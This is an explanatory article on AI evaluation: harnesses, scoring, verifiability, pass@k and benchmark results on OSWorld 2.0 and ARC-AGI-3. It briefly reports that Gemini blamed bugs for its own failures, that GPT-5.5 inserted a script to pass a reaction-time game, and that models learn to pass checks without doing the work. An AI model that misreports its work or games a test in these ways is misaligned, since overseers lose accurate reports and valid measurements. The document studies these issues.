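# Can AI systems be evaluated on any task their developers can specify?

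## What an AI evaluation consists of and what the claim says

An AI evaluation is a test of whether an AI system has a certain ability or body of knowledge, or of how well it does a certain task. The task can be narrow, such as sorting spam from ordinary email, or it can stand in for a much broader ability, such as understanding what another person is thinking. Developers use the results to decide which version of a model to release, customers use them to choose between products, and governments use them to judge risks such as misuse in cyberattacks.

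For a long time, AI systems could be tested only on the tasks they were built for. Large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can be tested on tasks that nobody had in mind when building them. Hu (2026) writes in *AI Model Evaluation*, an article in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, that such models "can be evaluated on any task that can be represented in natural language". A broader form of the claim covers any task that a developer can specify, including tasks that come with files, software tools or a whole computer environment. The scope of both claims depends on what an evaluation contains and what it means to specify a task.

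### The parts of an evaluation

Hu gives a small example that contains most of the parts of an evaluation. A researcher wants to know whether a model can do mathematics. That ability is the construct, which is what the researcher wants to measure, as distinct from the final score. Nobody can observe it directly, so the researcher chooses a task that should use it, such as multiplying two three-digit numbers. A task is a piece of work for an AI system, together with its instructions and any files, tools and limits. The researcher then writes 1,000 test items, each a single line such as "Calculate 417 * 286 =".

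Evaluators don't all use the same terms. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guidance document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls a single question a "test item" and a single attempt at it a "trial". Evaluators from nine countries and the European Union wrote it. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from the AI company Anthropic, calls the single item a "task". Both documents allow for several trials per item, because a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare systems.

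The harness is the software that sits between the item and the model and gives the model tools, memory and repeated turns during a test. For the multiplications, it only needs to send each line to the model and save the reply. If it also offers a calculator, the same 1,000 items test whether the model can use a calculator. The harness can change scores greatly. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture for a course on training language models, Lambert cites one environment in the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 on which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that people had built by hand for it.

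Even without tools, somebody has to decide how to get an answer out of the model. Open Evals, a team at the AI company Hugging Face, describes two common ways. The evaluator can let the model write freely, or give it several possible answers and compare the probabilities it assigns to them. A model that assigns a higher probability to 119,262 (the right product) than to three wrong numbers might well have produced a different wrong number when writing freely. Models also read text in small pieces called tokens, and developers differ on whether to split a number into single digits or larger chunks, which affects how well the model calculates. The team gives this as the reason almost no evaluation consists purely of arithmetic, so the multiplication test is more a teaching example than an example of current practice.

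The scorer, which may be a program, a person or another model, turns the model's output into a score. A program suits multiplication because it can compute the right product itself, but it still has to find the model's answer in a reply that might read "119262", "119,262" or "roughly 119 thousand". Lambert notes that format mismatches can take a model's score from 60% to near zero. Scoring an agent, which is a model in a harness that takes many actions towards a goal, also requires deciding where to look for the result. For example, an agent may report that it has booked a flight, and Anthropic advises checking whether the reservation exists in the database.

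A metric combines the results on individual items into one number. Hu offers two for the multiplications. Accuracy is the share of items with exactly the right answer, and mean error is the average distance between the model's answers and the right ones. The two metrics can rank models in opposite orders. A model that gets 900 of 1,000 products right and misses each of the others by 10,000 has an accuracy of 90% and a mean error of 1,000. A model that misses every product by 20 has an accuracy of zero and a mean error of 20. An accountant would want the first model, but somebody who needs quick estimates of floor area might prefer the second.

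The last part is the baseline, the score that people or a simple method get on the same items. A pocket calculator would get all 1,000 right, while most people working in their heads under time pressure would get few. Whether 90% is impressive depends on which baseline the researcher compares it with.

### From one test per system to almost any test

In 2019, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, described the machine learning systems then in use as "narrow experts". Their builders collected examples of correct behaviour on one task, trained a system to imitate them, and tested it on similar examples they had held back. The system estimated p(output | input), the probability of an output given an input. The task does not appear in the formula because the builders had fixed it in advance. A spam filter built this way can only classify the message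 "Calculate 417 * 286 =" as spam or ordinary mail.

Radford and colleagues reasoned that a general system should estimate p(output | input, task), the probability of an output given both an input and a task. The user can conveniently supply the task in language, because an instruction such as "translate to french" can go in the same string of text as the sentence to translate. The researchers' model, GPT-2, was trained only to predict the text of about eight million web documents. It matched or beat three of four baseline systems on CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, without using the test's more than 127,000 training examples.

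The GPT-2 paper also contains an early and much more modest form of the claim. Because the model could assign a probability to any string of characters, its developers could "evaluate our LMs on any dataset". They measured how well the model predicted the text, so the text itself supplied the correct answers. Testing multiplication requires somebody to compute the answers, and evaluating most work that people care about requires more than that.

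*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced the successor model, GPT-3. The researchers gave it every task, including three-digit arithmetic, purely as text, with no further training. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2022), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, then trained a model on more than 60 datasets that they had rewritten as instructions, and it became substantially better at tasks outside its training. A researcher can now test whether a model can multiply by writing one sentence, where this once took thousands of worked examples and a training run.

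The tests changed accordingly. Hu describes a move away from formal linguistic exercises, such as labelling parts of speech, towards reasoning by analogy and expert knowledge. According to Lambert, the leading evaluations have more recently become whole pieces of professional work, which models do inside a harness with files and tools.

### Four readings of the claim

"General models can be evaluated on any task" can mean at least four things:

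1. A model can attempt any task that someone specifies.
2. Someone can score any attempt.
3. The score measures what the evaluator meant to measure.
4. Developers can train a model to master whatever they can score.

The multiplication test easily meets the requirements for attempts and scoring, because any current language model will respond to the line and a short program can mark the response. Whether the score measures what the researcher intended depends on what she wanted to know. If she wanted to know how reliably the model multiplies three-digit numbers when asked in this format, 1,000 items drawn at random answer her question well. But Hu's researcher wanted to know whether the model can do mathematics. There are 900 × 900 = 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, few enough for a computer to store every product in a table. A program that only looked up the answers would get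 full marks, though nobody would say it could do mathematics. Conversely, a model with some real grasp of mathematics may do badly because of the way its developers split numbers into tokens.

The multiplication test also does well on mastery. A computer can easily produce practice problems with correct answers, and developers can train a model on them until it stops making errors. But the four readings don't each depend on the one before, since developers could train a model to multiply perfectly and still learn very little about whether it can follow a proof.

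A current model told to "write a good history of the town" will also attempt the task, and will return several thousand words within minutes. It will probably do so even if the only useful records are in uncatalogued boxes in the town hall basement, where it cannot read them. A model can attempt a task without having what it would need to succeed.

The history is harder to score. A program can count the words or check whether thirty important dates appear, but the instruction asked for a *good* history, and people who know the subject may disagree about which of two drafts is better. Anthropic reports the same problem with agents that write research reports, where experts may disagree on whether a synthesis is comprehensive, and the standard for a market survey differs from the standard for a scientific report. Similarly, a history for the town's schoolchildren would need different qualities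 from one for a lawsuit over common land. Someone can always give the draft a score, but there may be no score that competent readers would accept as a measure of its quality.

The checklist of dates therefore counts as scoring in the literal sense, but it fails as measurement. A dull chronicle that contains all thirty dates gets full marks, while a fine account of how the mill closures changed the town loses points for leaving out the opening of the railway station. A model trained against the checklist would probably become very good at including dates. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei proposes as a law that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify, but he also observes that checking all the statements in an essay may take longer than writing it.

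### Three senses of "specify"

Much of the disagreement about the claim comes from the word "specify", which people use for three different activities.

One way to specify a task is to describe it in words. "Write a good history of the town" and "multiply these numbers" are both specifications in this sense. Examples can also form part of a specification. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) distinguishes specifying a task directly from specifying it by demonstration, and recommends demonstration where, for instance, the output must have an unusual format. A developer might paste in two histories of neighbouring towns and ask for a third like them. The model can then attempt the task, but neither the description nor the examples provide a method for marking the result.

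A person can also specify a task by supplying a procedure for scoring it. Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy on "specifying objectives (e.g. classification accuracy, reward functions)". A reward function is a rule that scores what a system does during training. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* repeats Karpathy's contrast between older software, which automates "what you can specify", and AI, which automates "what you can verify". In that contrast, "specify" is closer to spelling out exactly how to do the work than to supplying a way to score it.

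A task's description may not determine how to score it, even when the task looks simple. Anthropic points out that two engineers who read the same written specification may come away with different ideas of how the system should handle unusual cases, and that a set of tests settles which is right. The phrase "mean error" is similarly ambiguous. Suppose a model's first answer is 1,000 too high and its second is 1,000 too low. The mean error is zero if the scoring program keeps the plus and minus signs, because the errors cancel, and 1,000 if it ignores them. The program also needs a rule for replies that contain no number.

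The remaining sense of "specify" is to state what one really wants to know. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science uses the word this way when it tells evaluators to specify what they are evaluating for before they build or run anything. "Can this model do mathematics?" is a specification of this kind, and so is "Could the town council publish what this model writes without having a historian check it?"

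The strength of the claim depends on what "specify" means. If it means "describe", it is plausible that AI systems can attempt any task their developers specify, but the claim leaves open whether those attempts can be scored. If it means "supply a scoring procedure", the claim is nearly true by definition, because a developer who has specified the task already has a way to score it. The test still has to run, the model needs access to its materials, and the scoring has to finish in time to be useful. For example, checking whether historians still cite a model's work in thirty years is a scoring procedure, but it can't help someone choose a model this month.

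If "specify" means "state what one really wants to know", the claim becomes a substantial empirical one. It says that for every such question there is some test whose scores answer it, and that could be false. Evidence for a particular test would have to come from outside its scores. For the multiplications, a researcher could check whether models that multiply better also do better at algebra and proofs, and whether they keep their advantage when somebody rewords the items. (Validity theory, which psychologists and educational researchers developed for human tests, deals with evidence of this kind.)

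A clear scoring procedure can still fail to measure what its writers wanted. Anthropic describes a customer-service benchmark in which the model Claude Opus 4.5 had to handle a flight booking. The model found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better solution than the test's writers had foreseen, but the scorer marked it as a failure. For ordinary benchmark results, Open Evals recommends the cautious claim that a model is the best "on these samples for this specific task", which the evaluators hope is a good proxy for the capability they care about.

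## Why general models can be put to almost any test

Most tests of a general model use text, images, code, or control of a computer's screen, mouse and keyboard. An evaluator who can put a task into one of these forms doesn't need a new system for it. Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, describes an app he built that took a photo of a restaurant menu and returned pictures of the dishes. It needed software to read the names of the dishes, an image generator, and a web service to run them. He later saw that a user could give the photo to Google's Gemini model and ask it to draw the dishes onto the menu. An evaluator needs only some photos and a sentence of instructions to test Gemini on this task.

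Models that can control a computer can be tested on even more tasks. Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* describes AI Village, a website whose operators give leading models a computer and a goal. In one round, the models had to sell merchandise, and they sold some. Gemini then wrote a blog post blaming technical bugs for its difficulties, but these were mostly due to its inability to click in the right place.

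Some work is hard to put into any of these forms. One of Toner's colleagues manages research finances at Georgetown University, a job that involves several awkward web portals, guidance documents that are partly out of date, and knowing whom to ask for an exception. An evaluator could describe her job in a paragraph, but much of what she needs to know isn't written down.

Models are also more convenient to test than people. A developer can start a thousand copies of a model, give each the same files and instructions, and discard them afterwards. A person can't retake an exam as if for the first time, but an evaluator can give a model the same insurance claim twice, changing only the claimant's name, and be sure that it starts the second attempt with no memory of the first.

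Because a model's answers can vary from run to run under identical conditions, evaluators have to estimate a success rate. If a model succeeds on 90% of n independent items, the standard error of the measured rate is √(0.9 × 0.1 / n), which is 4.2 percentage points with 50 items and 0.9 with 1,000. In *Successful language model evals*, Wei recommends at least 1,000 items because scores on small tests can vary widely from one stage of a model's training to the next.

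### Tests that organisations write for themselves

A test of a general model can begin with a description of the task, so an organisation can write a test for work that no public benchmark covers. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) describes a procedure under the heading "Specify → Measure → Improve". Its example is a sales team that wants a model to turn suitable incoming emails into scheduled product demonstrations "while staying on brand". Sales experts write down what the model should do at each decision point and collect what OpenAI calls a golden set, which is dozens of example emails with the outputs the experts want. The team reads 50 to 100 outputs from an early version and sorts the errors by type. It then tests later versions against the golden set and the known errors, in conditions close to real use. A model can do some of the grading if the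 experts regularly check its grades.

The firm needs only its own sales staff to agree on what a good reply is. But even OpenAI, which sells models to such firms, concedes that some qualities are "difficult or impossible to measure" and that rubrics (written lists of criteria) can give too much weight to superficial points. Anyone can count the booked demonstrations, but the people who wrote the golden set have to judge whether a reply stayed on brand, and they may disagree about the next email.

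### Asymmetry of verification

How much work a test takes to run depends largely on how hard the answers are to check. Some tasks are much easier to check than to do, which Wei calls asymmetry of verification. A sudoku can take a long time to solve, but checking a finished grid is quick. A website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but any user can soon tell whether it works.

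Other tasks are as hard to check as to do, or harder. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Essays can take longer to check than to write. Anybody can propose that people eat only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether the diet benefits a general population. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes a case in which a delay in checking did great harm: chemists could synthesise thalidomide before biologists could check its long-term side effects. Catalini, Hui and Wu are much less worried about AI that finds mathematical proofs, because people can check a proof without understanding how the system found it.

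Wei's website example is less clear-cut than his sudoku example. A user can see that the photos load, but not whether the site leaks passwords or would fail under ten times the traffic. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calls such checks one-sided. They test conditions that every correct solution must meet, so a failure is good evidence of a mistake, but a pass is much weaker evidence that the solution is correct.

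Preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes a competition mathematics problem trivial to mark, and good test cases save a programmer from reading through someone else's code. Sometimes it helps only a little. For the request "Name a Dutch soccer player", Wei suggests a list of famous players, but a marker would still have to look up anyone not on it. Somebody has to do this work in advance, and *Veritas* (2026) notes that most tasks collected from real-world use come without a checker.

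An answer key also requires that somebody already knows the answer, but some problems can be checked without a key. The sudoku checker in *RLVE* (2025), a collection of automatically generated training problems, tests whether a grid obeys the rules without comparing it with a stored solution. Kim, in *Rethinking Verifiability*, contrasts such problems with competition mathematics, where checking a bare answer without the key is almost as hard as solving the problem. The difference matters when evaluators want to test a model on problems that nobody has solved, because those have no key.

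Kim's contrast may be too sharp for checkers that are themselves language models. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, a 2025 comparison of models as solvers and checkers, models generally checked well the tasks that models also solved well. Sudoku and a standard logic puzzle called 3SAT were easier to check than to solve, as theory predicts, but so were two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and AIME. (Some of the models may have met similar AIME problems in training.)

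### Verifier's law

In July 2025 Wei turned the asymmetry into a prediction about training, which he calls verifier's law. Besides the claim that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify, the law holds that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". Wei breaks verifiability down into five conditions:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on which solutions are good.
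2. Fast to verify: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable to verify: many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. Low noise: the verdict follows the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem by how good they are.

The reasoning behind the law comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. A fast check that runs on many attempts at once allows more rounds of training in a day, and an accurate, finely graded score makes each round more informative. Wei's example of a problem that meets all five conditions is finding the smallest hexagon that fits around 11 hexagons with sides of length one. Google's AlphaEvolve, which proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best, has worked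 on this and similar problems.

Checking can be slow even in mathematics. In the theorem-proving experiments of *RLVP* (2026), the model produced each step of a proof in milliseconds, but the proof checker took seconds to respond. The remedy was to run many checkers in parallel, which can make up for some of the lost speed. A reward that starts with little noise may also not stay that way. According to *The Verification Horizon and the Anchor That Doesn't Move* (2026), a paper from the developers of the Qwen models concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves, because the model also gets better at passing the check without doing the work.

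Karpathy gives a shorter list in *Verifiability*, a post from November 2025. He asks how far an AI system can "practice" a task, and requires an environment that is resettable (a new attempt can begin), efficient (many attempts are possible) and rewardable (an automatic process can score each attempt). Both lists cover speed and scale, but Karpathy adds the ability to start again and leaves out Wei's criterion that people agree on the score.

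Beckett (2026), in *The Verifiability Gap in Production Engineering*, describes changing the structure of a large database while customers are using it, which is probably the kind of work where the lack of a reset matters most. In his view, the main problem for models is that this work lacks the feedback loop of ordinary coding. It may be easy to see afterwards whether the change succeeded, but a model can't practise on the live database if a failed attempt destroys customers' records. Engineers can build a copy with simulated traffic, but the value of practising on it depends on how closely that traffic resembles real customers' activity.

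### The five conditions applied to a summer plan

Toner mentions planning a child's summer camps as an informal test for AI. For example, a family with children aged seven and ten might want nine weeks covered for under $6,000.

Everyone will agree on whether a family's summer camp plan stays within the budget and respects the camps' age limits. They may not agree on whether it is a good plan, because the ten-year-old wants to go sailing with her friends and her father would rather she kept up her maths. A program with a table of camps can check the dates and prices of 10,000 plans, each in well under a second, but the family can try only one and won't know until September whether the children enjoyed it.

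The noise is also considerable. A plan can satisfy every constraint and still make both children miserable, and a week of rain can spoil a well-chosen camp. As for continuous reward, the parents can easily rank plans by cost or by weeks spent with friends, but to get a single ranking they would have to decide how many dollars a week with a friend is worth.

The task meets all five conditions if the plan is judged on whether it fits the constraints at a low price. But if the plan is judged on whether the children will have a good summer, the task fails on agreement, speed, scale and noise, and it has a continuous reward only if the parents invent one.

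The parents could rate every camp for each child, assign a value to time with friends, and have a program add up the points. All five conditions would then hold, and a model (or an old-fashioned scheduling program) would probably find an excellent plan by that measure. But the parents would have done much of the hard thinking themselves, and the score would measure how well the plan matched their opinions in spring. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) reaches a similar result in a theoretical model of human effort, where automatic checking reduces the work of reviewing and correcting but not the work of specifying what one wants.

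### From scoring a task to mastering it

Wei's main evidence for the law is that most proposed benchmarks are easy to check and AI systems have so far solved them. The best accuracy on SWE-bench, a test of software repairs, rose from 4.4% to 71.7% in a year, according to Catalini and his colleagues, whom Murray cites in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*. Developers have also organised their training around checkable tasks. In a year-end review quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy describes reinforcement learning on automatically checkable rewards as the major new training stage of 2025.

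Wei points out a weakness in this record. He writes that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet his first four conditions, and that benchmarks that don't meet them would struggle to become popular. He gives some of the reasons in an earlier essay on evaluations. Researchers want a single number, grading they can trust and a test that is easy to run. He thinks BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks that he liked, never caught on because it was so hard to run.

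The tasks in the record are therefore mostly ones that are easy to check. The record shows that AI can usually be trained to do such tasks, but not how much harder other tasks are, because it includes hardly any of them. Business use has a similar bias. Murray reports that firms have adopted AI mainly where people can check its output quickly. This bias doesn't undermine Wei's narrower claim, which is only about tasks that are easy to verify, but it does weaken the argument that the record shows AI will master whatever a developer can describe.

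Models' ability at a task depends only loosely on how easily the answers can be checked. A program can instantly check how many times a letter occurs in "strawberry", yet models got it wrong until their developers fixed the problem. Karpathy now explains uneven ability by some combination of whether a task is verifiable and whether labs care about it. He attributes much of the improvement in chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to the chess games that OpenAI added to the training data. Conversely, Wei recalls that models became good at summarising and translating faster than researchers could develop good tests, so the researchers stopped measuring those tasks. Karpathy accepts that models can learn uncheckable tasks by imitating people or by generalising, but he considers imitation a weaker method and generalisation a matter of luck.

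Nobody has measured the "proportional" part of the law either. Neither ease of training nor verifiability has an agreed unit. A researcher could take one model and one task, reverse 5%, 10% and then 20% of the checker's verdicts, and record how much more training the model needed to reach the same success rate. That would cover only noise, and she would still need a way to compare a fast but noisy checker with a slow but accurate one. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) shows theoretically that where people differ irreducibly about the right answer, no checker that always gives the same verdict can be perfectly accurate, and the variance of the noise in the reward is proportional to the disagreement. How much that noise slows training is a separate question.

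The law also depends heavily on what "possible to solve" means. O'Reilly discusses the factoring of very large numbers, where an ordinary computer can check a proposed answer almost at once by multiplying the factors, but would need years to find them. If AI never factors such numbers, a defender of the law can reply that the task wasn't possible to solve, and if that reply is always available, no failure can count against the law. *Verification is Not the Silver Bullet* (Keles, 2025) argues against the implication that models should be able to solve any perfectly verifiable task completely. The law would be easier to test if "possible" were defined independently, for example to mean that some person has already done the task. Wei does at least give a rough date, as he expects that within the next few years AI will solve any solvable problem that meets all five conditions.

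Training may also fail to teach a task that is possible in principle. Reinforcement learning builds on successful attempts, so the model must sometimes succeed. A model that succeeds once in 100 tries will produce about ten successes in 1,000. If it succeeds once in a million tries, there is a 99.9% chance that 1,000 tries will contain no success, and a checker that only marks answers right or wrong then gives the model nothing to learn from. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats this search for rare successes as the main difficulty with checkable rewards. Partial credit helps where somebody can devise it, but there is no obvious way to do so for factoring, because a program can check whether a proposed factor is correct but not how close a wrong one came.

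## Turning a described task into a test that runs

OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices*, a guide for developers, suggests testing a model that summarises transcripts on 1,000 transcripts with reference summaries. A test of office work has to include much of the workplace. An office assistant would understand "Please submit my expenses for the conference trip" without further explanation, but to test a model on it, somebody has to supply a trip, receipts, an expenses system and an employer's rules.

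The benchmark *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) includes an expense claim of this kind among its 108 computer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. A researcher has attended the NeurIPS 2025 conference and given a talk at Stanford, and she wants her employer to pay for the registration, flights and accommodation.

### Staging an expense claim

Yuan and colleagues began with the instructions. They told the agent that they wanted a submitted claim, and that the receipts were in the inbox, the charges in the bank account, and the claimant's personal details in an earlier expense report. They left out the employee number, the cost centre and the account codes. Including these would have made the task mostly a test of form filling. If they hadn't mentioned the earlier report, the task would also have tested whether the agent thinks of looking there.

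They also had to decide how much background to supply. An assistant who had worked there for a year might know that conference flights go under account code 10120. The agent has to find the code in a policy document, which is open on the screen when it starts. The receipts include a real one from Airbnb, which lists four nights at $461.50, a service fee of $260.61, taxes of $247.38 and a total of $2,353.99. An invented receipt with a single figure would make the task easier. The names, dates and amounts also have to agree across the inbox, the bank and the earlier report, or the agent would run into unintended contradictions.

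The researchers host their own versions of 31 web services, including email, banking and team chat, so that tests don't touch real accounts. Every model starts from the same state, and a program can inspect what the model has changed. A model that does well on these copies may still fail on real sites, which change their layout and block automated visitors.

Tools and permissions also affect what a task measures. In the official runs, the agents look at screenshots and work mostly through mouse and keyboard actions. During the expense claim, the agent opened a terminal and wrote a short program to assemble three attachments. Without permission to run programs, it would have had to build them in a word processor, and its score would have depended more on its skill with menus. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a harness that gives agents direct access to the command line as well as the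 screen. Sometimes extra access defeats the purpose of a task. In a task using Chrome's dinosaur game, GPT-5.5 inserted a script that read the picture and pressed the keys. It reached the passing score, but the run didn't show whether the model could react to a moving screen in time.

The evaluator must also decide when to stop a run. Yuan and colleagues allowed 500 steps, and the expense claim took 493. At step 290 the agent was still filling in the first page of the form, so a limit of 300 would have ended the run without a claim. Limits affect some models more than others. Running out of steps or time seriously hampered Claude Opus 4.7 on 26 of the 108 tasks and GPT-5.5 on only one. GPT-5.5 scored about the same with 150, 300 or 500 steps. A limit on money would also favour GPT-5.5, which cost about $25 a task. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 a task, or nearly $8,000 for the whole benchmark.

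### Full credit and partial credit

The agent submitted the claim and scored 0.76 out of 1. It had made small mistakes about the location for the daily allowance and left out a few images from the attachments. OSWorld 2.0 averages about 27 checkpoints per task, which the scorer applies to the final state of the computer, whatever steps the agent took.

There are two ways to combine the task scores. If sᵢ is the score on task i, between 0 and 1, and there are N tasks, then the formulas in *RSIAgent* (2026), which reports another agent's results on the benchmark, are:

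- Partial = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N
- Binary = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

The expense claim adds 0.76 to the sum in the first formula and nothing to the count in the second. On long tasks, the two results can differ widely. Suppose a task has 27 equally weighted checkpoints, and an agent has a 97% chance of passing each one independently. Its expected partial score is 97, but it passes all 27 only about 44% of the time (0.97²⁷). Real errors aren't independent, because one misread rule can spoil several fields, but a longer task still gives the agent more chances to make an error.

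Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in the original experiments, had a partial score of 54.8 and a binary score of 20.6. The two metrics can also rank set-ups differently. When Yuan and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.7 send several actions at once instead of one at a time, its binary score rose from 13.9 to 18.2, while its partial score hardly changed (from 49.1 to 48.9). The binary gap amounts to about five tasks, so some of it may be chance.

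An accounts office that sends back every faulty claim would want the binary score. A developer may prefer the partial score, which can show improvement long before a model fully completes any task. But the partial score is a poor guide to how much work the agent saves, because somebody would still have to find out what was wrong with each faulty claim.

Newer models score higher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, at roughly 40 minutes a task, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%, at roughly 75. Readers need to know which metric these scores use before comparing them with Opus 4.8's, because 72.6% would be 18 points above its partial score but more than three times its binary score.

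Results reported under the same benchmark name can also come from different test setups. Yuan and colleagues accept comparisons only within one official release, since later corrections to tasks or websites can change scores. They used the June release and all 108 tasks, while the *RSIAgent* results come from the August release and an 82-task subset. In the *LongHorizon-Harness* runs, the Qwen model that performed the tasks also judged the open-ended checkpoints and played the user. Yuan and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both of those roles.

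### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 shows more clearly what the harness contributes, because the nonprofit that runs it tested one model on the same games in two harnesses. The games are small and turn-based, and they come without instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and how to win. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both sets of results from September 2026. The Standard harness is minimal and the same for every company's models. The model decides what to write in its visible notes and carries them forward through the game. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long (OpenAI calls this compaction).

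| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

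The two figures people usually quote, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different reasoning effort settings. At the same setting, the gap between the two harnesses is 36 points at max effort and 45 at high. Effort changed scores a lot in the Standard harness but very little in the Provider Adapter harness, where Astra scored 96.7% even with effort set to none. The Provider Adapter runs also cost less at every setting.

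ARC Prize publishes the result of a single run, not an average, so small differences between rows may be noise. All twelve runs cost more than the $10,000 limit in its published testing policy, so Astra would have had no score if ARC Prize had enforced that limit.

The Standard result is the right one for comparing companies' models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in that harness, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.2% for Anthropic's model. ARC Prize had time to test Opus 5 only at high effort, so the closest comparison is with Astra's 54.8%. The Provider Adapter result is more useful to a customer who plans to use Astra with OpenAI's memory features. It isn't comparable with Sol's 7.8%, although many news reports compared the two. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage did so too.

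ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness that let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards and patrols, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, fight and predict the patrols' movements. ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The people who set the human baseline did not have such tools.

### What a low score shows

Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to get a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, further training or a larger computing budget. Two months before the Astra tests, OpenAI had investigated why Sol did so badly on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports, from records of the games, that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again before each move. Sol could still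 see past moves and brief notes, but the oldest messages also disappeared once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

OpenAI turned on the two settings that Astra later used in the Provider Adapter harness. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI was testing its own model and had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's results for Astra later pointed the same way. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a standard approach without provider-specific settings makes comparisons fair. Fairness is a good reason to keep the Standard harness for rankings, but it doesn't make 13.3% the most that Sol could score.

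A score puts a floor under a model's ability. If A is the best success rate the model could reach in any set-up, and S is its true success rate in one particular set-up, then S can't be higher than A. Sol's 13.3% showed that it could do at least about that well, and 38.3% raised the floor. Neither figure sets a ceiling. (Luck, leaked answers or cheating can make even the floor too high.)

Evaluators keep finding that changes to the test setup can have large effects on a model's results. Lambert cites tests on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work, in which making time limits three to five times longer raised GPT-5.2's score by 6 to 15 points. He also cites three bugs in the software running Kimi K2 that kept its rate of successful tool calls below 20%. After they were fixed, the rate reached 99.9%. Open Evals' *What is model evaluation about?* warns that some models do terribly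 if the evaluator omits a system prompt (standing instructions at the start of a conversation) that they need. More resources don't always help, though. GPT-5.5, for example, scored about the same at three different step limits.

Showing that a model can't do a task therefore takes more work than showing that it can. An evaluator can check the failed attempts for problems with the set-up, try several harnesses and larger budgets, and see whether the score stops rising. Even then, somebody may later find a better prompt. A company choosing a model for its existing software has an easier question, because it only needs to know how well the model works in that software.

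### How many attempts count

A model that fails once may succeed on the next try. If it has a 20% chance of success on each of five independent attempts, the chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵ = 33%, so the chance of at least one success is 67%. Evaluators call this pass@5, or pass@k for k attempts.

In practice, nobody knows the 20% in advance. Lambert gives the usual method of estimating pass@k for one problem, which is to run n attempts, count the c successes, and calculate

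pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all failures. With two successes in ten attempts, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252 = 78%. Putting the observed rate of 2/10 into the simpler calculation gives 67%, but over many repetitions of the experiment that shortcut comes out too low on average.

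If a model scores 20% on a benchmark with one attempt per task, its score with five attempts, called pass@5, depends on how its successes are spread across the tasks. Pass@5 would be about 67% if every attempt at every task had an independent 20% chance of success, but it would still be 20% if the model always solved one task in five and never solved the others. Scores also depend on the settings used to generate answers. Lambert notes that a higher temperature, which makes a model's answers more varied, can lower pass@1 and raise pass@100.

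Pass@5 is a sensible measure when someone can easily recognise a successful attempt. A programmer with good tests can generate five versions of a program and keep one that works. But an agent that attempted the expense claim five times would send the accounts office five claims for the same trip. An employer would care more about whether the agent could handle five different claims without a mistake. With a 20% success rate per claim, the chance of that is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, and with a 90% success rate it is still only 59%.

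### Work that is hard to stage

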